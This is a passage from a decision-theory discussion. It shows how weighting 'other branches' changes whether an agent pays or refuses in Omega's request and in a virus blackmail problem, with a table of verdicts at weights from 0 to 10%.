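The left side is the discounted benefit to the selves that the blackmailer leaves alone, and the right side is the extra loss to those who receive a threat anyway. When w is 1, the condition becomes the usual rule of refusing when r is below c/L. The table applies smaller weights to Omega's request and to the virus.

| Weight on other branches | Omega's request | Virus, threat ratio 0.1 | Virus, threat ratio 0.001 |
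|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| 0.5% | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| 3% | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| 10% | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

The table contains every pair of verdicts, including paying both Omega and the blackmailer. With a weight of 0.5%, an agent can refuse Omega and also resist a blackmailer who rarely makes mistakes. But neither problem gives a reason to set the weight at 0.5% rather than 3%, at which the agent would pay Omega.
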